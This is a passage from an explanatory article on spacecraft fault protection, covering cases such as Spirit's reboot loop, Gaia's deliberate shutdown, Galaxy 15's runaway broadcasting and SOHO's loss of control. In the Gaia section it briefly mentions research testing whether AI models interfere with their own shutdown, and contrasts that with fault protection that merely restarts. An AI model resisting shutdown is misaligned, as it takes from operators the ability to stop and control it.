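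The burn was also small. On 24 September controllers had tested the same type of thruster for 8 minutes 42 seconds, which changed the craft's speed by 11.4 m/s. At that rate, 37 minutes would give about 48 m/s, less than a tenth of the change planned for NEAR's first burn.

The result was an orbit of 75 hours instead of 58. Under Kepler's third law, the size of an orbit grows with its period *T* as *T*^(2/3), so the new orbit is about 19% larger than the planned one:

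*(75 / 58)^(2/3) ≈ 1.19*

If the lowest point is unchanged, the highest is about 11,000 km further out than planned, close to the 10,000 km that Faisal reports.

ESA had planned from the start to shrink the orbit with a series of burns. A thruster lowers an orbit most efficiently near the planet, where the spacecraft moves fastest, and a single long burn would continue well past that point and waste fuel. Using several burns also lets navigators measure each new orbit before the next burn. After the burn that was cut short, they recalculated the rest of the series, and ESA says no extra burns are needed.

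A week before the two orbiters were due to separate, Emily B wrote that the date was still 9 December in Germany (10 December in Japan). Scientific work should start in April 2027. CNN, in *Software glitch disrupts spacecraft’s long-awaited arrival at Mercury* (2026), warned that the spacecraft's "troubles may not be over". That caution is reasonable because, although a plan with many burns can absorb one that falls short, it also gives an unresolved fault in the thruster software more chances to recur.

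### Deciding in advance when not to stop

An alarm during a burn may be false, as NEAR's was, or it may be the first sign of a fault that will destroy the spacecraft. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *F* the loss if the craft carries on with a real fault, and *S* the loss from stopping. If stopping would avoid the damage, it is the better choice when:

*p × F > S*, or *p > S / F*

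In quiet flight *S* may be a few days of work, so even a doubtful alarm justifies safe mode. During an orbit-insertion burn *S* can be nearly the whole mission, so the craft should stop only if the fault is almost certainly real and would be at least as damaging as missing the planet. Engineers rarely have good values for these numbers, but they have to make some such comparison when they choose the limits and responses, which the spacecraft then simply applies.

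The simplest adjustment is to relax a limit only while it would be misleading. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that NEAR's software should have ignored its accelerometers during the engine's brief start-up, or at least smoothed the readings more or used a higher limit. A short exemption would have let the engine start and kept the check for the rest of the burn. The check was needed because a thruster pushing sideways for 15 minutes could have sent NEAR badly off course.

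Besides changing limits, engineers can disable the response, so that an alarm no longer leads to safe mode, or provide a spare part that takes over and finishes the job. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's design rules put completing a critical event ahead of the spacecraft's safety, and they call for measures like these.

When Cassini reached Saturn on 1 July 2004, its main engine had to fire for about 96 minutes to slow it enough for Saturn to capture it. A radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth, so by the time controllers saw a fault and answered, the burn would have been over and Cassini might have been leaving Saturn. It carried a second main engine for this reason. If the first had failed, the fault protection would have switched to the second and resumed the burn. At other times, a serious fault would have put Cassini into safe mode to wait for orders. The first engine completed the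 burn without needing the second.

A spare computer can do the same for a list of commands if it has a copy. New Horizons' spare did not yet have the flyby commands when the main computer restarted on 4 July. Once both computers had them, the spare could have continued the sequence after a switch without waiting for orders from Earth.

For the flyby, the team put New Horizons into what it called encounter mode. If a fault occurred in this mode, the probe would correct what it could, signal for help and return to its timetable, rather than abandon its observations, point its antenna at Earth and wait. New Horizons had no engine burn to complete at Pluto, but it was going far too fast to stop or turn back, and the best views would last only hours. If the three-day recovery in early July had come a week later, the probe would have missed the whole encounter.

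The probe's computers and its distance from Earth were practically the same just before and just after the change to encounter mode. The team, rather than the probe, had judged that the pictures of Pluto would be worth the risk. The team members made that judgement on the ground, where they could argue about it and test the commands on a replica, and they chose the date it would take effect.

Encounter mode had its own risk, since a probe that keeps working through a fault may suffer damage that safe mode would have prevented. The mission's leaders accepted this risk for the days around the flyby because New Horizons had only one chance to observe Pluto, and a healthy probe that missed its observations would have been little use for the mission.

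## Mars rovers: Spirit's restart loop and protection while driving

A rover can safely stop almost anywhere on Mars, unlike a probe in the middle of an engine burn. But a solar-powered rover also has to switch off most of its electronics at night to avoid draining its batteries. In January 2004, NASA's rover Spirit could no longer do this because its computer kept restarting to clear an error that restarting couldn't fix.

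### Spirit falls silent

Spirit landed on 4 January 2004, three weeks before its twin, Opportunity. On a normal sol, or Martian day, the rover woke for scheduled radio sessions, some directly with Earth and some through orbiters. It slept through most of the night with its computer and receiver off. On sol 18 (21 January), the direct signal stopped 14 minutes early, and the team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia.

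In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson describe what followed. Reeves was the architect of the rover's software, and Neilson led the work on its fault protection. For most of three days, their team had little information beyond the times at which signals arrived.

| Sol and local time | What reached Earth | Cause, as engineers later worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 09:16 | The direct signal ended early | An instrument test had created many new files; memory ran out and the computer restarted |
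| 18, 14:00 | Nothing from the main dish | A restart had erased the record of the dish's position, so the software abandoned the session and switched to emergency radio rates |
| 19, 01:45 | 2 minutes 20 seconds of filler, through an orbiter | The computer restarted before any data reached the radio |
| 19, afternoon | A reply to a command sent at the emergency rate | The emergency rate had applied since the previous afternoon |
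| 20, 09:55 | One garbled packet | The computer restarted ten minutes into the session |
| 20, 11:50 | A full session, with a record of many restarts | The session fell in a one-hour gap between restarts |
| 21, 11:00 | A signal at a time reserved for low-power emergencies | The batteries had run low overnight and a hardware circuit had disconnected them |

Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) reports a briefing by mission manager Jennifer Trosper. The garbled packet seemed to come from the year 2053, and the engineers cheered when they realised it was only corrupt. Later data showed 77 restarts. The software restarted at intervals of 15, 15 and 60 minutes, then repeated the pattern, so 77 restarts would take about 38 hours. That roughly fits a loop that began early on sol 19.

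The data also showed that the rover was warmer than expected and its batteries lower, as if it had been awake all night. The team ordered it to shut down and, 50 minutes later, to send a beep. The rover sent the beep, which it could not have done if it had shut down.

### Why restarting did not help

Spirit kept its data in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. Whenever the computer started, it built an index of those files in its working memory, which a restart clears. A design flaw made the index keep an entry for every deleted file, so its size depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held. Trosper initially attributed the restart loop to too many files in flash. Reeves and Neilson later showed that deleting files would not have shrunk the index unless the team also removed the folders.

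The index started with 256 kilobytes of memory and could take more from a shared pool of about 4 megabytes. Engineers had planned to measure its memory use in tests before choosing its final settings, but they never finished the study, and the index had no upper limit on the memory it could take. Because another setting was also wrong, the software suspended a program that asked for memory after the pool ran out, without warning, instead of returning an error.

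By sol 19 the result was a loop:

1. The computer started and rebuilt the index, which used up the free memory.
2. A program tried to create a file, could not get the memory it needed, and stopped.
3. A health check found the stopped program and ordered a restart.
4. The restart cleared the working memory but left the flash as it was, so the computer returned to step 1.

The health check was sound, because no program was supposed to stop in this way and a restart fixes any error that originates in working memory. After the first restart on sol 18, Spirit ran for about two hours before the next one. But the cause was in the flash memory, and by the following morning the error was recurring at every start.

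The designers had prepared for repeated errors. The computer counted its restarts and used the count to set the delay before the next one, so that people would have time to intervene. It also alternated between stored copies of its software in case one was damaged. But neither measure changed how the computer used its flash memory, and every copy of the software opened the same overgrown file system.

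The loop became dangerous because it also kept Spirit awake. The suspended program held a lock on the file system, and the shutdown procedure had to wait for that lock before it could turn the computer off. It had no time limit, so it waited indefinitely while the electronics drained the batteries. When the charge fell too low, a separate protective response ordered a shutdown, but it got stuck waiting for the same lock.

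The last layer of protection was a circuit on the battery charger board that did not depend on the software. Between 04:28 and 06:15 on sol 21, it disconnected the batteries and the electronics finally shut down. The rover's clock kept running because it had its own connection to the batteries. At 08:57, sunlight on the solar panels woke the rover.

### Starting without the flash

The team could command the software not to use the flash file system, a state engineers called "crippled mode". The radio hardware could carry out this command without the software, by setting a bit that the computer checked at startup. If the bit was set, the computer created an empty file system in working memory and gave it the same name as the one in flash. Other programs could then run unchanged, though they had much less storage and its contents were lost overnight.

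Trosper said the team tried the command because of a hunch by the lead software architect. On sol 21 they sent it repeatedly for more than two and a half hours. After it took effect, they ordered Spirit to sleep for 24 hours and then asked for a beep. This time Spirit did not reply, which meant the shutdown had worked. Opportunity was due to land within 12 hours.

The bit lost its setting whenever the power went off, so controllers had to resend the command each morning. On sol 27 they deleted files and folders left over from the flight to Mars, and Spirit started normally. They later erased the whole flash memory in small pieces, checking after each one that the stored software was intact. Spirit resumed science on sol 33.

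Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode, "the [Mars Exploration Rover] mission may well have been lost". The idea came from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission, and engineers had not designed the mode for this fault. It worked because it removed a large, complicated part of the start-up while leaving the rover able to receive commands, as a spacecraft's safe state must.

### Counting the retries

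A failed restart is evidence about the cause of an error. Suppose that a fraction *π* of errors have a lasting cause that no restart can remove, and that a restart fails to clear any other error with probability *f*. If each attempt is independent, the probability that the cause is a lasting one after *n* failed restarts is:

*π / (π + (1 − π)fⁿ)*

With the invented values *π* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.1, the probability starts at 5% and rises to 34% after one failure, 84% after two and 98% after three. By then another restart is almost certainly useless and still uses power. The usual remedy is to allow a few retries and then do something different.

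In April 2004 the team sent both rovers new software that did this. It entered crippled mode by itself after several restarts. In simplified form, the new start-up worked like this:

```
at each start:
    if recent_restarts >= LIMIT or no_flash_bit is set:
        create an empty file system in working memory
    else:
        open the flash file system
    wait for commands
```

The count of restarts has to be stored where a restart cannot erase it. The limit on restarts also has to fit the power supply, because a rover that restarts ten times at half-hour intervals is powered on for five hours. Reaching the limit must trigger an action that can help. On NEAR, the protective rule did nothing once the spacecraft had reached its limit on switches between computers.

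The new software also limited how long the shutdown procedure would wait for the lock. If shutdown still failed, the rover's alarm clock would cut the power and, at night, leave it off until sunrise. The software also let controllers set crippled mode permanently.

The team chose not to cap the size of the index, although Reeves and Neilson call a cap the correct solution. A cap might have exposed other behaviour that nobody had studied, and testing for it would have delayed the update on rovers with limited lifetimes. Instead, the team changed the software to remove the entries for deleted files at each start, and controllers stopped all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. The team could have noticed the problem before landing, because data from one rehearsal showed memory steadily shrinking. But the project had gone from concept to launch in three years, and nobody had found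 time to analyse the data.

NASA's rover Curiosity had nearly the opposite failure in 2013. Its computers also need to shut down regularly so that a nuclear generator can recharge the batteries. On sol 200, a faulty flash chip left several programs hanging, and the main computer could not turn off. Watchdog timers are meant to restart the computer when software stops resetting them, but the software kept resetting them, so the computer never restarted. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a note on the lessons of the incident, the batteries could have run down within three to six days.

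Controllers switched to the spare computer within 16 hours, using a command that bypassed the software. They had 35 days before the Sun came between Earth and Mars and cut off commands for 25 sols. The spare used the same software and kind of flash memory, so they could not fully trust it either. They later added a timer that limits how long the computer can stay on, whatever its programs are doing. The note recommends that future missions keep enough hardware commands to recover without software, and that spacecraft be able to report their condition without a file system.

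### Protection while driving

Driving brings dangers that a restart cannot fix. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by the AI company Anthropic, lists sliding, tipping, spinning the wheels and getting beached. Anthropic's model helped plan two drives by Perseverance, a NASA rover that landed in 2021. On the second, Perseverance covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. If a radio signal took 20 minutes each way, the rover would have travelled about 65 metres between the start of a problem and the arrival of an order to stop.

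Rovers therefore check the ground ahead with pairs of cameras. A rock appears in slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the shift gives its distance:

*Z = fB / d*

Here *B* is the distance between the cameras, *f* is their focal length in pixels and *d* is the shift in pixels. If *B* is 0.4 m and *f* is 1,000 (both invented values), a shift of 40 pixels puts the rock 10 metres away. An error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 25 cm. For a rock 40 metres away, the same error changes it by about 4 metres, so the cameras give a useful map only of the ground nearby.

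Software turns many such distances into a height map, marks slopes and rocks the rover should avoid, and compares possible paths between them. Perseverance's system, called AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints, the points on a route that planners send from Earth. Anthropic notes that AutoNav cannot plan very far ahead.

A height map shows the shape of the ground, but soft sand can look as flat as rock. In spring 2009 Spirit became embedded in soft soil at a place called Troy and never got out. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, reported the embedding in *Amnesia-Like Behavior Returns on Spirit* (2009).

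For this reason a rover also needs limits on what it measures as it moves. A tilt limit guards against tipping. A limit on motor current can catch a wheel jammed against a rock, because a motor draws more current when it has to push harder. Slip is the share of the wheels' turning that does not move the rover forward:

*slip = 1 − (distance travelled / distance the wheels turned)*

The software can find the distance travelled by comparing pictures of the same rocks before and after each step.

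Suppose planners order a 30-metre drive in one-metre steps. The rover must stop if it tilts more than 20°, if a motor draws more than 3 amps for half a second, or if slip exceeds 40% on two steps in a row. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Step | Distance travelled | Slip | Tilt | Highest current | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.95 m each | 5% | 6° | 1.2 A | Continue |
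| 13 | 0.85 m | 15% | 8° | 1.5 A | Continue |
| 14 | 0.55 m | 45% | 9° | 1.9 A | Over the slip limit once; continue |
| 15 | 0.45 m | 55% | 9° | 2.2 A | Over the slip limit twice; stop |

The wheels have turned 15 metres, but the rover has moved only 13.25. It cancels the other 15 steps, stays where it is and sends the measurements at its next radio session. The tilt and current never came near their limits, so without the slip check the wheels would have gone on digging. A limit of one step would have stopped the rover earlier, but a single bad comparison of pictures could then have ended a drive. The rover does not try to drive out, since reversing might dig it in deeper. People look at the pictures the next day and decide what to do.

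Without the rover's report, people on Earth may be unable to tell whether it has protected itself or failed. In January 2009 Spirit received its driving commands but did not move. An announcement carried by Lakdawalla (2009) lists the rover "properly sensing that it is not ready to drive" as one possible reason. But Spirit had also failed to save a record of its main activities that day to flash memory, so the team had to plan tests to find out what had happened. These gaps recurred that year. In JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events*, a team member suggested running the rover from working memory if the flash proved unreliable, much as crippled mode had done.

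A mission that lasts years loses little by waiting a day for instructions. But a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would run on a finite battery, face damaging radiation and be in contact with Earth for only about 40 hours of every 85. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system for such a lander that tries to repair faults instead of waiting in safe mode. A language model helps choose the scientific work, while a separate program detects faults and traces their source. The repairs range from retrying an action to recalibrating a damaged arm. The team has tested the system on a robot arm at JPL, but not in space.

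### Two drives planned with an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another planet along routes planned by generative AI. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. For 28 years, human planners had drawn rover routes by studying terrain images and data, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

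JPL's engineers used Anthropic's Claude models to plan these drives. The AI analysed orbiter images and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in JPL's rover language. The engineers had first given it data and advice from their years of driving rovers.

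The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. According to Anthropic, the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. People also reviewed the plans and made small changes. The drivers divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor because ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures did.

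JPL's and Anthropic's accounts of the route are not fully consistent. JPL announced that the route was made without input from human route planners, and that the AI used the same imagery and data they rely on. But Anthropic reports that Claude had not seen the ground-level images, and that people used them to correct its plan. Claude wrote most of the route, even with those corrections.

JPL does not list the limits on tilt, motor current or slip that applied during the drives. Its animation of the second drive shows Perseverance comparing possible paths on a height map made from its own data, so the onboard navigation was working as the rover followed Claude's waypoints. Claude's part ended before the rover started moving, but if its waypoints had led towards an unseen rock, the onboard system might still have steered around it.

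Both drives succeeded, but two are too few to show how often an AI's route would lead to trouble. Anthropic reports the engineers' forecast that Claude could halve the time needed to plan a route. Neither account compares the two routes with ones human planners would have drawn.

### Faults at Mars in late 2026

Less than a year later, Perseverance was parked with a radio fault. NASA (2026) announced on 19 November that teams were investigating separate problems with the rover and with Mars Odyssey, an orbiter that has relayed data from rovers since Spirit's mission.

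On 30 October Perseverance's main relay radio failed to send its usual "heartbeat" to the computer. Each heartbeat resets a counter, and after a set number of misses in a row the computer switches to the spare radio, according to the project manager, Steven Lee, quoted in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time* (Rabie, 2026). This time the radio missed 25 heartbeats, about 100 seconds' worth. Fault protection turned off the silent radio, switched to the spare and put the rover into safe mode.

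The response worked as designed, but after engineers brought the rover out of safe mode, they found that the spare radio was also faulty, transmitting at about half its expected power. They stopped using both radios while they looked for the causes.

Perseverance could still communicate directly with Earth, but much more slowly than through an orbiter. Posch (2026), in *NASA’s Perseverance And Odyssey Teams Investigate Technical Issues*, gives the rates as 800 bits per second for the direct link and 2 million through an orbiter. A one-megabyte picture would take almost three hours to send directly, compared with four seconds through an orbiter. The team paused the rover's scientific work to leave room for diagnostic data. On 7 December, David (2026) reported in *Perseverance Mars Rover* that new pictures from the science cameras had begun to appear, but left open whether the radio was fixed.

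Odyssey went into safe mode from 4 to 6 November, and engineers found that one of its reaction wheels had stopped. The orbiter needs three of its four wheels, and it had already lost one in 2013. With only two, it has to turn with its thrusters, which uses fuel even while it waits for instructions. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) reports an estimate that the remaining fuel would last one to two months if used this way. The stopped wheel moved during a test, and engineers hoped to have Odyssey working again in the last week of November.

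## Switching off a spacecraft built to restart: Gaia in 2025

In early 2025, operators at ESA had to switch off Gaia, a space telescope that still worked, and make sure it would never switch itself back on. The engineers working on Perseverance and Odyssey in late 2026, by contrast, wanted their spacecraft running again.

Gaia launched in December 2013 and measured the positions and motions of nearly two billion stars. It had to turn very steadily to do this, and it controlled its pointing with tiny jets of nitrogen. *The End Is the Beginning Is the End, Is the Beginning* (Nogueira, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the operators' own account, reports that Gaia used 55 kg of gas over ten and a half years. By January 2025 only about two weeks' supply remained. The team ended scientific observations on 15 January and used the rest of the gas for engineering tests.

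### Why Gaia could not stay where it was

Gaia orbited L2, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth on the side away from the Sun. Orbits there are unstable, and Gaia had needed more than 60 small burns to hold its position. Without them it would have drifted, perhaps into the path of other telescopes near L2, or back towards Earth.

In its space debris rules, ESA (2023) counts orbits around such points as Earth orbits, so a mission must leave them when it ends. Gaia was already in space when ESA adopted the policy and had no formal duty to comply, but its team decided to follow the rules as far as possible. The team required a less than 10% chance that Gaia would return to the Earth-Moon neighbourhood within 100 years, and aimed for about 1%.

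The rules also cover passivation, which they define as permanently emptying, deactivating or making safe any store of energy that could break up the spacecraft. According to an ESA handbook on the rules, an abandoned craft can explode if fuel and oxidiser leak and mix, if heat raises the pressure in a tank until it bursts, or if a short circuit makes a battery overheat uncontrollably. ESA is working towards a new version of the rules in 2030, and its slides *SDM compliance evolution* give a provisional target of a 91% probability that passivation will succeed.

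This definition leaves out the radio, which has its own rule. In *Space services*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, requires every space station to carry a device to stop its transmissions immediately on command. The ITU warned in a circular that some designs might not include one.

Gaia's operators could command its transmitters off, but the transmitters might have come back on. In ESA's *Farewell, Gaia! Spacecraft operations come to an end* (2025), Tiago Nogueira, one of the operators, explains that Gaia's spare systems allowed it to reboot after a radiation storm, a micrometeorite impact or a loss of contact with Earth. If the operators had only cut the power, Gaia's solar panels might later have received sunlight, and the computer could then have restarted and begun transmitting years after the mission ended.

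### Two unplanned safe modes

Gaia's fault protection interrupted its operators twice in the spacecraft's last ten weeks. Gaia's two telescopes were fixed 106.5° apart, but since the start of the mission the angle between them had varied several hundred times more than the design allowed. The most important of the final tests investigated why. The team planned to turn Gaia gradually to face the Sun, which would alter how sunlight heated it, and measure how the angle changed.

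During the first turn, between 20 and 22 January, Gaia entered safe mode, which switched off many of its subsystems and upset the stable temperature that the test depended on. Restoring that stability took about three weeks. Gaia entered safe mode again on 10 March, three days after the first of two burns to remove it from L2, and this time the team recovered it quickly.

The team had left enough slack in the schedule to finish every planned test and add a few more. The two safe modes also slightly changed the size of the burns, but not the overall plan. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difficulties of this period, which some of the team called "reverse commissioning", to operating Gaia in unfamiliar ways after a decade of near-routine work.

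### The last two days

The team split the final work into seven steps. They did the first three on 26 March and the rest the next morning.

1. They uploaded files of commands for Gaia to run later. Two of these files, named after the Douglas Adams novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*, contained the final shutdown steps.
2. They changed the fault protection from its routine settings to ones suited to the burn and the shutdown.
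3. They configured the radio so that they could exchange data with Gaia and measure its distance at the same time.
4. At 05:00 UTC on 27 March they began loading the commands for the last burn, with an instruction that would disable most of the fault protection partway through it.
5. Before the burn started, they corrupted two of the copies of the software stored in the main computer. They overwrote one with the names of about 1,500 people who had worked on the mission and some 140 farewell messages.
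6. At 06:21 the burn began. It ended at 08:34, having changed Gaia's speed by almost exactly the planned 120 m/s.
7. They started the stored shutdown files, which switched off the transmitters and then, at 08:54, the computer's processors.

According to ESA's news release, the team corrupted the software after switching off the instruments, rather than before the burn. Both accounts are probably right, because Nogueira and colleagues call step 5 only the first part of the computer's passivation, and the release quotes an engineer, Julia Fortuno, whose job that day was to corrupt the processor modules so that the software could never restart.

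The instruction in step 4 depended on the burn's two purposes. The first 65 m/s would put Gaia on a safe enough path around the Sun. The remaining 55 m/s would use up fuel, because Gaia had no way to vent its tanks. Gaia kept its adjusted fault protection until it should have passed 65 m/s, then disabled most of it.

This reverses the usual arrangement for a critical event, in which engineers relax a spacecraft's protections during the most important part of a burn. But Gaia's team could probably have recovered from an interruption and tried again, because radio signals reached the spacecraft in about five seconds and the team had booked almost 12 extra hours of antenna time. After 65 m/s, letting a real fault continue unchecked would have done almost no harm. Gaia still had to carry out its shutdown commands, which may be why the team left a few protections on.

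False alarms were also becoming more likely. The pressure in Gaia's tanks fell as they emptied, and towards the end the thrusters would be working below the pressures they were qualified for. The team had some confidence they would cope because similar thrusters on Rosetta, an earlier ESA comet probe, had run steadily at even lower pressures. During the burn, the team watched for rough thrust and were ready to end the burn themselves.

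Nogueira and colleagues calculated that the final chance of a return was 0.695%. ESA expects Gaia to pass Earth every 14 years at a distance of about 10 million km (*A milestone for the Gaia mission*, 2025). Gaia trails Earth, so it will orbit the Sun 13 times in those 14 years.

### "Really don't want to be switched off"

Nogueira says in the news release that switching off a spacecraft sounds simple, but "spacecraft really don't want to be switched off". He was speaking to the public about a machine he knew well, and he goes on to describe its spare equipment. Still, from the control room, Gaia must have seemed to resist being shut down. An operator who turned off one computer would still have had to deal with a spare, and cutting the power would have worked only until sunlight reached the solar panels. The team therefore had to disable the layers of protection in a planned order.

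Gaia could not detect that its operators meant to end the mission. It might have restarted because, to its fault protection, a power cut ordered from Earth could look the same as one caused by a micrometeorite. A system that resisted being switched off would have had to distinguish the two and respond differently to the deliberate one.

Gaia also produced no new responses as the team shut it down. When the team corrupted its stored software, it did not copy the software elsewhere, and no other part of the system took over from the disabled monitors in a way its engineers had not programmed. Its responses had been useful for years against radiation and broken parts, but they were a fixed list that the team could read and work through.

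Most importantly, operators could change every protection by command. Gaia accepted the new fault-protection settings, disabled most of its own monitors on schedule, and ran the files that shut it down. Calling this cooperation would also credit Gaia with too much, though a person who did the same would be cooperating fully. Gaia's resilience covered what its designers had planned for, and nobody had planned for its retirement in enough detail. One lesson Nogueira and colleagues draw is that engineers should design a spacecraft for disposal and passivation from the beginning.

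A machine with no interest in its own survival can still restart after its owners have finished with it, and if they can no longer command it, they may have no way to stop it. This differs from what researchers look for when they test whether AI models interfere with their own shutdown, but a transmitter that can't be turned off is a problem for its operator in either case.

### Galaxy 15 keeps broadcasting

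The satellite company Intelsat had this problem with Galaxy 15 for most of 2010. The satellite relayed television to North America from geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 km above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. It last responded to commands at 09:48 UTC on 5 April, according to *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010).

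Everything else on board seemed to work. Galaxy 15 kept its antennas pointed at Earth and its panels at the Sun, and it went on transmitting at full power. But Intelsat could no longer command the small burns that held it in place, so it drifted east towards other companies' satellites. There it would rebroadcast signals meant for them, which could disrupt their services.

The satellite had an off command, as the ITU's rule requires, but the command could work only if the satellite was able to act on it. According to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010), Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to try to get a response. It then sent a much stronger signal, hoping to overload the power system and force a shutdown, but this also failed.

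The remaining hope was that Galaxy 15 would eventually run out of power. Its reaction wheels gradually sped up as they absorbed small outside forces, and Intelsat could no longer command the thruster firings that slowed them. Once the wheels reached their top speed, the satellite would turn away from the Sun and its battery would drain. Hall (2011), in *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis*, reports that Intelsat's engineers expected this to restart critical systems and perhaps restore control.

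They first predicted it would happen in late August or early September, then revised this to between 28 November and 29 December. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) attributes the delay to time spent in Earth's shadow, which slowed the build-up in the wheels.

Galaxy 15 lost its lock on Earth on 17 December, and its payload soon shut down for lack of power. The battery took another six days to drain. Intelsat's engineers believed that the wheels were overloaded for only half of each day, and that the satellite steadied itself and partly recharged during the other half, though Hall knew of no telescope observations that could confirm this. On 23 December the unit that handled commands lost power and reset, and controllers put the satellite into safe mode. Intelsat said the unit had worked as designed, according to Satellite Today's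 *Intelsat Restores Power to Galaxy 15; Recovery Efforts Underway* (2010). *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) dates the reset to 17 December, which seems to be when the payload shut down.

Intelsat had therefore spent 262 days waiting for the kind of restart that Gaia's team worked to prevent. The systems that kept Galaxy 15 powered and stable worked so well that they also kept the faulty command unit from losing power, which delayed Intelsat in regaining control.

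Galaxy 15's drift did less harm than many people had feared. Clark reports that it made 15 close passes of other satellites, which the operators handled by rerouting signals. Intelsat's Tobias Nassif said there had been "very little, if any, impact on service", and Intelsat put its own costs at perhaps less than $1 million, according to the SpaceNews article *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*. But Galaxy 15 carried equipment that improved satellite navigation for aircraft, and when it drifted too far, air traffic in Alaska lost the expected service.

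Investigators from Intelsat, the manufacturer and the Aerospace Corporation had not finished their report when Nassif briefed journalists in January 2011. He said a static discharge had disrupted the satellite's software, and that the investigators had ruled out solar activity as the cause. The source of the charge was still unknown.

Intelsat's repairs to Galaxy 15 included new software to keep the satellite responsive after another discharge. Intelsat also added a timer that would turn the payload off after 21 days without certain commands from the ground. This timer was meant only to silence the satellite if nobody could command it, whereas Cassini's command-loss timer was meant to restore the radio link.

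It was needed in August 2022, when Intelsat lost its link with Galaxy 15. The link failed on 10 August, returned on the 14th and failed again the next day, according to the company's filing with the American regulator, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). If no command got through, the payload would switch off by 31 August.

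The payload shut down, but accounts differ on how. Via Satellite (2022) reported that Intelsat's engineers had shut it down. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down as satellite continues to spiral out* (2022) says that it shut itself down on 31 August. The timer is the likelier explanation, since 31 August was the programmed deadline, exactly 21 days after the first failure. Galaxy 15 stopped transmitting within three weeks instead of eight months, but it was still drifting, and Intelsat had to coordinate its passage with other operators.

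### SOHO's operators switch off the wrong gyroscope

Operators of the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint ESA and NASA spacecraft that had been observing the Sun since 1996, successfully used the override to disable a protection that was giving them accurate information. SOHO spun out of control on 25 June 1998. In its final report, the joint investigation board found that nothing on board had been wrong beforehand and attributed the loss of control to a series of mistakes on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

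SOHO normally kept one side facing the Sun, and it had three gyroscopes to measure how fast it was rolling around that line.

| Gyroscope | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measured roll in safe mode | Not spinning |
| B | Triggered safe mode if the roll was too fast | Working, but at first on the wrong setting |
| C | Measured roll when the computer fired the thrusters | Working, but A took over its role after the first safe mode |

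Gyroscopes wear out, so in 1997 the operators changed a command sequence to switch off gyroscope A when SOHO did not need it. Any sequence that switched off A also had to turn on a function that would restart it in an emergency. The person who made the change did not know this and left out the command to turn on that function. Nobody outside the operations team heard about the change, and nobody used that part of the sequence until 24 June 1998.

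Another error that day left gyroscope B reading 20 times the true roll rate. This set off a false alarm at 23:16 UTC, and SOHO entered a safe mode that relied on the stopped gyroscope, A. The operators corrected B's setting but did not notice that A had stopped.

They began the recovery about two hours later. The computer corrected each reading from A for a known drift of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ radians per second. A stopped gyroscope has no drift, so the correction itself looked like a slow roll. After 14 minutes, or about 840 seconds, the imaginary error had grown to:

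*2.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 840 ≈ 0.0024 radians, or about 0.14°*

The thrusters then fired to correct it. SOHO actually began to roll, but A still read zero, so the computer detected no effect and kept the thrusters firing. Within a minute, B detected the roll and triggered safe mode again.

The operators now had one gyroscope that read zero and another, B, that showed a changing roll. They decided that B was faulty and switched it off, which left the alarm that depended on it disabled. When they tried the recovery again, the thrusters started after almost the same interval, and this time nothing stopped the roll from building up. SOHO tilted more than 5° from the Sun and entered safe mode a third time, but because safe mode had no working measure of the roll, it made the motion worse. The last data arrived at 04:43:56 UTC.

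SOHO's designers had given the operators time to avoid this. Its safe mode could hold for at least 48 hours, and the computer saved the last three sets of readings before each emergency. Those readings would have shown that A was not spinning. The written instructions told the operators to check both. The board concluded that confirming A's condition at any point in the five-hour emergency would have prevented the loss. Standard procedure also called for a formal review before declaring that such an important part had failed, but nobody convened one.

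They were in a hurry to return to a crowded schedule of scientific work. In March they had also taken a shortcut out of a safe mode, which immediately led to another safe mode but did no lasting damage. The board thought this had given them false confidence.

SOHO's operators sent many of the same kinds of commands that Gaia's team sent in 2025, since both teams switched off working equipment and disabled alarms. Gaia's team had worked out in advance what each protection did and when they could do without it, whereas SOHO's operators decided quickly, based on two conflicting readings, without asking why a gyroscope would show no movement at all while the thrusters were firing.

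It took until 16 September to turn SOHO back towards the Sun, according to ESA's *SOHO pointing at the Sun again* (1998). All its instruments were working by early December, but ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) noted that SOHO no longer had a spare gyroscope for measuring roll, so recovering from any future emergency would be riskier.

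## Processors and circuit breakers that cut their own power

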